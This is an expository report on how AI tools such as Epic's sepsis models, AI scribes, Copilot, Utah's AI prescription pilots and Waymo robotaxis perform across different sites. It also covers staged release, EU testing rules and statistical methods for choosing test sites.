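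Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

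In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition but was not wrong.

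The place and the definition both changed, so these two figures don't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to Michigan, though people often cite the fall to 0.63 as a failure to generalise.

A later study compared the performance of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for these hospitals, all below Epic's range. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill.

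Patel and colleagues also pooled outside tests of Epic's other tools.

| Epic tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside tests, pooled | Range of outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

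Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly right on average, but it would have misled some hospitals. In one study of surgical patients at seven hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Some of the other variation in the table comes from unusual groups of patients, such as the people with COVID-19 in the study with the lowest deterioration result. The sepsis row is also less varied than it looks, because nine of its eleven results come from the same network.

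### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis at each.

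| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures proved fairly accurate. The new version also beat the old one at all four systems, where the old version's scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. As with agent benchmarks, the ranking transferred better than the scores.

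An alert threshold chosen at one hospital could work badly at another. Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a threshold score of 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was so rare there that four in five flagged patients did not have it.

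Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres, which had sicker patients and more late cases. Hospital routine also mattered, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The analysis had to leave out 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, but only 9.8% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory would therefore get less from the same software, even with identical patients.

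All four systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so these results do not apply to a hospital that installs it as delivered. The alerts were also live during the study. If they prompted doctors to order more tests and antibiotics, they may have made some patients meet the definition of sepsis, which would inflate the AUROC. Wong and colleagues think this probably had little effect, since sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels.

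The definition of sepsis alone can affect a model's measured accuracy almost as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. For the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions they used. The highest and lowest values differ by 0.09, compared with 0.10 across the four systems in the other study.

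At Mass General Brigham, counting only scores from before the first order for lactate (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis) reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 under the sepsis definition used to train the model. In the four-system study, a similar check lowered it by at most 0.02. A buyer comparing two published AUROCs therefore needs to know the point after which each study stopped counting scores.

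Rules outside the hospital can also matter. IBM publicised agreement as high as 96% between its Watson for Oncology system and a panel of specialists on lung cancer, but a Korean study of colon cancer found 48.9%, or 65.8% on a looser count. Lobentanzer attributes the gap partly to local treatment guidelines and insurance rules. How much of the gap they explain is unclear, because the two figures concern different cancers. Whatever the size of their effect, reweighting patients could not correct for it.

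### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. A third of them had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third to a scribe called Nabla, and a third to neither. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla, relative to the control group (95% confidence interval, 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

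Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. About 15% of those with access never used their scribe at all, according to Lobentanzer. The trial measured the effect of offering a scribe, which depends on use:

effect of offering = share of visits with the scribe × effect in those visits

If Nabla made no difference to visits where physicians didn't use it, and notes for both kinds of visit would otherwise have taken equally long, it cut writing time by about 32% where they did use it (9.5 / 0.295). The same calculation for DAX gives 5%. Low use therefore made both effects smaller but does not explain why DAX did worse. The difference between the products was close to the smallest the trial could detect. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports a difference of 7.8%, with an interval from 0.1% to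 15.5%.

DAX has produced different results elsewhere. In a randomised trial at the health system Providence, clinicians spent an average of 2.5 fewer hours a week on after-hours documentation, TechTarget reports. Lobentanzer cites a third study, which was not randomised, in which documentation took 46 seconds less per patient but after-hours work increased. The three studies measured different things, in different years and with different versions of the product, so the differences in results can't be attributed to the sites alone. Still, a hospital relying on any one study would have wrongly predicted the results of at least one other.

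Trials at other sites have mostly found modest savings:

- At the University of Wisconsin, 66 practitioners in two states got a scribe in random order over 24 weeks. Their documentation time fell by 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, according to Consultant360. The vendor did not fund the trial, and the university bought its licences, as Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, disclose.
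- Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had clinicians at Duke University try two products in random order. One saved more time and pleased them more, though both reduced burnout.

In the largest comparison, 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems adopted an AI scribe. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records overall. The smaller overall reduction suggests that some of the time saved went into other work on the records. The study was not randomised, and clinicians at four of the five systems chose whether to have a scribe.

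Epocrates reports that clinicians who used their scribe in more than half of visits saved more time. But people tend to use a tool most where it helps them most, so a hospital that pushes everyone to use it more could see smaller savings from the added visits. At UCLA, doubling the use of Nabla to 59% of visits would double the 9.5% saving only if the scribe worked as well in the visits where physicians had chosen not to use it.

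Users' impressions are less reliable than logs. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The records showed that clinicians spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, and that figure covered only the 57% who had used the scribe heavily.

Hospitals and physicians also joined these studies in different ways. UCLA recruited physicians through referrals from department leaders and mass emails, so they were probably more interested than their colleagues. In a study of six health systems that measured burnout after 30 days, an executive of Abridge, the scribe's maker, organised its use at the sites, according to Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025). Even without intending any bias, a vendor can end up with sites where its product is easy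 to install and the managers are friendly.

### Copilot and office assistants

Companies have run similar trials with software developers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues report three in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, including one at Microsoft and one at the consulting firm Accenture. In each, a randomly chosen group of developers got GitHub Copilot, the code-suggestion tool used in the 2022 freelancer experiment. Developers with Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, according to Lobentanzer.

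Microsoft owns GitHub, so it is an unusual site for a test of Copilot. Its estimated gain was larger than the other company's, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two companies differed, let alone that the difference came from developers who already knew and liked the product. Many developers with access did not use the tool, and changes within the companies disrupted the comparison. Pull requests are also a count of output, a kind of measure METR avoided in its first trial.

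Results can differ as much between tasks as between employers. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of assistants based on GPT-4o with 143 volunteers at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff chose either a task about reading insurers' reports or one about analysing data, and a random half then got an assistant. On the reading task, the assistant raised the quality of answers by 17% and cut the time from 50 minutes to 33. On the data task, it lowered quality by 12% and did not significantly reduce the time.

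An office's result would therefore depend on its mix of work. If both percentages held elsewhere, quality would rise by about 2.5% on average in a department that did equal amounts of each task, and fall in one that did mostly data analysis. The bank's volunteers had picked the task they preferred, so these estimates may not hold for staff who have no choice.

Managers are another likely source of differences, because they influence whether a team adopts AI and how much the team uses it. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 British and American managers one of three short videos. Compared with a neutral video, one about AI replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw the replacement video scored below the neutral group's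 average. A video about productivity gains had no significant effect overall, though it made managers with little experience of AI more willing to promote AI.

The experiment measured managers' intentions on the day, with no follow-up at their firms. But it suggests that managers' fear of job losses could bias a trial in the way Allcott described. If managers with this fear decline to host a pilot, and would also discourage their staff from using the tool, the sites that volunteer will show higher use than the rest. Merritt and colleagues also cite a case in which employees blocked a technology. Workers in Pakistani football factories misled the owners about a cost-saving method, and few factories adopted it.

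### General results or a test at every site

Researchers disagree about how to handle so much variation. Some want studies of many sites, because the average should hold more widely. The five-system scribe study argues that pooling makes its estimates less likely to reflect the details of one installation, and calls its results generalisable (quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*). But all five systems were academic, and their clinicians saw only about 20 patients a week. By Allcott's reasoning, their average is a good forecast for other academic centres but a doubtful one for a busy family practice.

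A better argument for this side is that small local trials are imprecise. The UCLA trial had about 79 physicians in each group, and its margin of error for Nabla was plus or minus 7.7 percentage points. A clinic with ten doctors in each group would have a margin of about 22 points if its doctors varied as much as UCLA's, so it could not distinguish a 9.5% saving from no saving or a loss. Studies of many sites can also show which site characteristics matter, as the sepsis studies did. Because of those studies, a specialist hospital can expect the model to do worse there than the average suggests before spending anything on a test.

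Others think that each organisation should test for itself. Wong and colleagues and Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals check Epic's models on their own patients, and the differences in alert thresholds are a strong reason to do this. Hospitals need to repeat these checks because patients, treatments and software change. Wong and colleagues cite *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and colleagues. Futoma (2021) discusses what a hospital needs to know to decide whether to buy a vendor's model or use one of its own.

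A local test could settle the choice between two AI agents that have the same public benchmark scores. Suppose a law firm gives both agents tasks from its own past cases, and its lawyers grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a junior colleague. If one agent averages 80% and the other 65%, the firm has a reason to prefer the first.

Such a result would not be evidence that the first agent is generally 15 points better. The firm's tasks would be as specific to it as Michigan's patients are to Michigan, and an accountancy firm might find that the second agent scores higher. The scores also would not show how much faster the lawyers would work with either agent. The firm would need skilled people to spend time writing the tasks and grading the answers, and it would have to repeat the test for every new model.

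The value of local testing therefore depends on what an organisation wants to know. A small sample is often enough to reveal errors in a single task, and a hospital can find its own alert threshold by running the sepsis model silently for a few months, as Mass General Brigham did. But a silent run cannot show whether alerts save lives, and neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured that. Detecting an effect on deaths would take a randomised trial with far more patients than most hospitals treat, so most hospitals would have to rely on data from elsewhere to answer that question.

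## Staged release: driverless cars and AI prescriptions

In a staged release, the operator tests a system in stages and uses the result of each to decide whether to begin the next. A hospital does this when it runs a sepsis model silently before turning on its alerts. If a stage goes badly, the operator can stop or go back a step before the fault reaches many people.

Opening a new stage always requires a prediction, because it brings users, tasks or a level of supervision that the last stage did not have. In Utah, a company is testing an AI system that prescribes acne treatments under progressively lighter supervision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far more miles than any pilot could, but had problems on a type of road that was new to most of its service areas.

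### Three stages of acne treatment

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of Nolla Derm, an app that issues first prescriptions for acne. The company says no US state regulator had authorised an AI system to do this before (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. It can choose only from an approved list of treatments applied to the skin.

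The app must either turn patients away or refer them to a person if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls these rules hard stops.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
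| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None stated |

To advance, the app must reach 95% agreement with the physicians, with no serious adverse events or missed hard stops, and the state must approve in writing. A severe adverse event at any later point returns the pilot to full physician review. The state and the company describe the stages similarly, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a single physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

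### What a clean record can show

If each case has the same probability p of a serious error, independently of the others, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and works well once n is above about 30.

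| Cases without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Even if the first stage passed without a serious error, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without one, it could still be about 0.6%, which would mean 300 serious errors if 50,000 people later used the app. The true rate may well be far lower, but the best reason to expect that is decades of experience with these treatments, and the pilot is too small to add much to that evidence.

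How well the hard stops are tested depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If five of the first 100 patients were pregnant or had severe acne, and the app caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. The physicians may not notice every miss either. If they rely on the same photographs and answers as the app, they too will miss a patient who wrongly says she is not pregnant.

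Chance also strongly affects whether an app meets the 95% agreement target. If the first stage produces 100 prescriptions, an app with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach the target 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would miss it 21% of the time. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. Even if that figure holds in Utah, the app could still fail the first stage. Agreement is also a crude measure, because a disagreement over the strength of a cream counts the same as a skin cancer that the app mistook for a harmless spot.

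In the third stage, a bad prescription that leads to no complaint has only a 10% chance of review. If a software update caused ten such errors in a month, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them was reviewed.

### 250 prescriptions of what?

These bounds apply only to patients and tasks like those in the test. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the original agreement, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. If 230 of them had been for blood pressure, all the other drugs on the list would have advanced based on a combined 20 cases.

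Utah has since changed this rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. If a group's prescriptions contained no errors, that would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate for that group, not just for the overall mix patients requested. The sample within a group can still be unrepresentative, for instance if nearly all the patients are young and take no other medicines.

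Nolla's patients are also a particular group of adults who have mild or moderate acne, found the app, agreed to let AI treat them and can photograph their own faces. Their results would be weak evidence about teenagers, who are excluded, or about oral medicines, which the app is not allowed to prescribe.

### Taking the physicians away

In the first stage, patients are using the app together with two physicians. The harm they suffer depends on both:

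harm in stage 1 = Pr(app makes a dangerous error) × Pr(both physicians miss it)

Suppose the app makes a dangerous error in 2% of cases and the physicians together catch 95% of these errors. In the first stage, one patient in 1,000 would get a dangerous prescription, and there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 would. In the second stage, the physicians see the case only after the prescription has gone out, so about ten of the next 500 patients would get a dangerous one. The absence of adverse events in the first stage is almost no evidence against this risk. The physicians' corrections are much better evidence of how often the app errs, because they record what it would have done alone.

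Early results from the Doctronic pilot should be interpreted with the same care. About three months in, the state reported no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The company's analysis of cases in which its system and the clinicians disagreed was more informative. It rated these disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers also identified potential weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

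Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot in an April 2026 letter, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

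Both pilots can advance to their next stage without evidence that patients are better off. The state planned to measure most of Doctronic's benefits in later phases, once it knew more about safety. Measuring a treatment effect for Nolla would require a comparison group.

### 271 million miles

Waymo's data come closer to a treatment effect, because the company compares its cars with human drivers. Over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports a wider gap for pedestrians and cyclists.

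Nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or a human driver, so the result depends on which human benchmark is used. A fleet that drives mostly in busy city centres faces more hazards than the average driver in the same county. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), a paper by Waymo researchers, therefore divides each county into small areas and reweights the human crash rates to match where Waymo's cars drive.

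Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human rate adjusted to match is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 1.2 would then be 75% below the adjusted human rate, instead of 57% below the unadjusted one. The same method can correct for the time of day, though the researchers had the data to do this only in San Francisco.

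The adjustment matters a great deal, but it can correct only for factors recorded in the data. Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so analysts must estimate how many are missing. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is fair if robotaxis replace the average driver but too easy if they mostly replace sober professional ones.

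The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the results by city.

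| Area | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Overall | 68% lower |

The independent study supports Waymo's main claim, although it covers fewer miles and counts all crashes, not just those with injuries. It also found that Waymo's cars crashed 24% as often as human drivers in Phoenix but 65% as often in San Francisco, so the Phoenix result would have been a poor predictor for San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as another exception. The average reduction of 68% is therefore a rough guide to a city where Waymo has not yet driven, even if the cars and software are the same.

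### Construction zones on the freeway

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all the lanes behind them. The restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, for driverless testing and commercial service, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

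The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because a rare condition barely affects an average over all miles. Suppose Waymo's cars spend one mile in every 10,000 near a construction closure, or about 27,000 of their 271 million miles. If they had injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate, the total would rise from 185 to about 187, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82.0% to 81.8%. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone would not change the figure.

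A new type of road poses a further problem because the earlier miles may include none of its hazards. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so its record probably reflects mostly city streets. Reweighting that record cannot add data on closures or traffic breaks that the cars never encountered.

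The company also cannot wait until it has driven enough freeway miles to compare death rates. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven about that far on all roads combined, and the freeway count would have to start from zero.

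A more practical gate would count encounters instead of miles, much as Utah now counts prescriptions in each medication group. Waymo could test its cars at closures on a track, or on freeways with a safety driver, and allow driverless freeway trips only after a set number of encounters without an incursion. After 300 such encounters, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 1%. If the cars met 1,000 closures a week, that rate would mean about ten incursions a week, so the regulator would have to decide how many encounters to require. The encounters would also need to vary, because repeated passes by the same row of cones are not independent tests.

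In response, Waymo stopped freeway rides in California and every other area that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This makes sense even though its crash rates differ so much between cities. Those rates depend on local traffic and drivers, but a fault in recognising closures is probably present wherever the software is used.

### European rules for tests on real people

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems on real people before the systems go on sale. Its Article 60 covers listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A company must get a national authority's approval for its test plan, register the test, and finish within six months, or twelve with an extension. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse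 or disregard the system's decisions.

These rules protect participants, but most also make the test less like ordinary use. Consent means only volunteers take part and they know about the study, which brings back two of the errors in List's formula. The overseers become part of the system, like Utah's physicians. Six months may also be too short to show whether users lose interest or grow careless. There are good reasons to accept these drawbacks, and a company can partly make up for them by continuing to collect results after release, which the Act requires for high-risk systems.

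Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Who enters a regulatory sandbox

The Act also requires each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox. This is a supervised programme, not a simulation, in which a company can develop and test a product with a regulator's guidance, sometimes on real users. Utah's version goes further by suspending or adjusting a state rule for one company for up to a year, with two possible extensions.

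Companies choose whether to enter these programs. Nolla's parent company, for example, applied to Utah for its exemption (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A company is most likely to apply if a rule blocks its product and it expects the product to pass review. A company that can already sell its product legally has little reason to accept monthly reports and audits. In Europe, small companies get priority access, so start-ups may be overrepresented.

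Regulators then select among the applicants. Utah sends proposals to independent clinicians and usually demands several rounds of changes. Its office says it is less willing to test a use when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. The pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients. This selection sensibly protects patients, but it means the results come from careful applicants doing low-risk work.

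The selection matters because Utah runs the pilots mainly to learn whether it should change its rules. A new rule would apply to every company wanting to prescribe by AI, including those that never applied or that the reviewers would have sent back. Nolla's record, however good, would be evidence about Nolla's own app. Utah would have a better basis for opening acne prescribing to everyone if it made each new company pass the same gates with its own patients.

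## Choosing where to test: mobile money in South Asia and other designs

Utah can make every company pass the same gates because only a few companies apply. A developer whose agent will work at thousands of firms cannot run a careful pilot at each one, so it has to test at a few and predict the results at the others. People often choose test sites that are convenient, as Opower's founders did when they began with their personal contacts. Economists and statisticians have developed better ways to choose, and some have estimated how much harm a bad choice does.

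### Why sites count for more than tasks

Suppose a developer picks J sites at random and runs n tasks at each. The variance of the average success rate is

Var(average) = B / J + W / (J × n)

B is the between-site variance, which measures how much the true success rate differs from site to site. W is the within-site variance, which comes from chance differences between tasks at the same site. Adding tasks at the same sites reduces only the W term.

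Suppose the true success rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between sites, so B is 0.01. Each task either succeeds or fails, so W is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

| Sites | Tasks at each | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2.6 |

A developer who ran 1,000 tasks at one site and ignored differences between sites would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points, about an eighth of the true value.

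New sites cost more than new tasks. If it costs F to set up a site and c to run and grade a task, a fixed budget gives the most precise average with

n = √( (W / B) × (F / c) )

tasks at each site. With a set-up cost of $5,000 and $10 for each task, that comes to about 90 tasks. A developer running 1,000 tasks at each firm should spend some of that money on more firms.

The formula assumes that sites are chosen at random, and adding more sites does not remove selection bias. If the firms that agree to a test have success rates 5 points above the market's average, and each firm is tested on 50 tasks, the typical error is 5.6 points with 20 firms and 5.1 points with 200.

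Even a perfectly measured average is a poor predictor of the result at any one firm. With a standard deviation of 10 points between sites, a new firm could be 20 points below the average, at 60%.

### Partial pooling

A firm that has run a short test of its own can combine its result with the average from other firms. Statisticians call this partial pooling:

estimate = w × (own result) + (1 − w) × (average of all sites), where w = B / (B + W / n)

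The weight w grows with the number of tasks the firm has run and with the variation between sites. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of the tasks at a firm in the market described above. After 20 tasks, w is 0.56 and the estimate is 69%. After 200 tasks, w is 0.93 and the estimate is 61%. If sites did not differ, the firm's own result would deserve no more weight than a result from the same number of tasks anywhere else.

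The economist Rachael Meager used this approach in 2019 to combine seven randomised trials of microcredit, each from a different country. Seven sites give only a rough estimate of B. If seven perfectly measured sites had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22, so the right amount of pooling would also be uncertain.

Seven sites are also too few to work out which site characteristics matter. The lenders in Meager's data differed in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion, among other things. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, therefore calculate a range of possible effects for an unstudied site instead of a single figure. The range depends on what the analyst assumes about how effects change with site characteristics. They illustrate the method by leaving out one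 country at a time and calculating its range from the others.

### Where to offer mobile-money training

Meager had to use trials whose sites other people had already chosen. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed work on choosing sites for new trials. It grew out of a trial in Bangladesh from 2014 to 2016 with 813 pairs, each made up of a migrant worker in the capital, Dhaka, and their family in Gaibandha, a poor district far away. A random half of the pairs learned to send and receive money by phone. The training cost about 886 taka ($11) per migrant. It increased the amounts sent home and reduced rural poverty.

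The researchers had picked Gaibandha partly because it looked promising. Carrying cash that far is expensive, extra money makes more difference to poor families, and a phone-payment network already existed there. Gechter and colleagues wanted to know where else in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan the training would be worth its cost, and which places to test first to find out. Each site is a migration corridor, meaning a home district and the district where its migrants work. After ruling out corridors where a survey would be impractical, they had 41 candidates in Bangladesh, 60 in Pakistan and 740 in India.

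Their model of how effects vary between corridors has two parts. One is a theory of migrants' choices. A migrant decides how much to work, spend and send home, and sends money by the cheaper of two methods. Sending one unit costs

traditional: 1 + distance × (a random amount)

mobile: 1 + fee + hassle

The hassle of using mobile money is lower where there are more payment agents and does not depend on distance. Training reduces it further, by about 40% according to the Bangladeshi data (95% interval roughly 5% to 62%). The theory predicts the effect of training in a corridor from its wages, incomes, household sizes and distance.

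The other part assumes only that similar corridors have similar effects, and leaves out the reasons for migrants' choices. It measures the distance between two corridors in standard deviations of length and of families' average income, and sets the correlation between their effects to exp(−distance²). The correlation is 0.37 for corridors one standard deviation apart and 0.02 for those two apart. The preferred version takes its predicted effects from the theory and gives both parts equal weight in determining how much a result in one corridor changes the predictions for the others.

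To value a set of test sites, a computer repeats five steps many times:

1. Draw a possible true effect for every corridor from the model.
2. Simulate the trial results at the test sites, including chance errors.
3. Use those results to update the predicted effect in every corridor.
4. Recommend training wherever the predicted effect exceeds the cost.
5. Add up the true effect minus the cost across the corridors that get training.

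The average total is the expected gain from testing at those sites, and the best set is the one with the highest average.

This method favours tests that could change a decision. Suppose a firm should adopt an agent if its effect exceeds 3 percentage points, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the forecast for a firm is 3 points, learning the true effect before deciding is worth 4 points on average. A vendor who wants a success story would instead test at a firm with a forecast of 23 points, where learning the true effect is worth less than 0.1 points because the firm would almost certainly adopt the agent anyway.

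### What a bad choice costs

The optimal corridors were mostly typical, similar to many others in length and income. Gaibandha and the corridor with the highest predicted effect were both near the edge of the Bangladeshi group. In India the corridors formed two clusters, so a single test near the middle of one would reveal little about the other.

The funder was paying for two trials in each country, with 2,000 households at each site. The table compares the best and worst pairs of corridors. The gains are roughly the proportional rise in spending per head at home, summed over household members, minus the cost.

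| Country | Expected gain per migrant, worst pair | Expected gain per migrant, best pair | Share of the gain lost with the worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.004 | 0.030 | 87% |
| Pakistan | 0.103 | 0.111 | 7% |
| India | 0.197 | 0.209 | 6% |

The choice of test sites seems to matter far less in Pakistan and India than in Bangladesh, but only because many corridors in those two countries would get training under the model whatever the tests find. Among corridors with at least a 25% chance of getting training and at least a 25% chance of not getting it, the best pair of test sites gains 41% more than the worst in Pakistan and 33% more in India.

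Adding sites did not always help, because each extra site has a fixed cost and, with the same total budget, leaves fewer households for the others. The expected gain began to fall at the third site in Pakistan and at five or six sites in Bangladesh.

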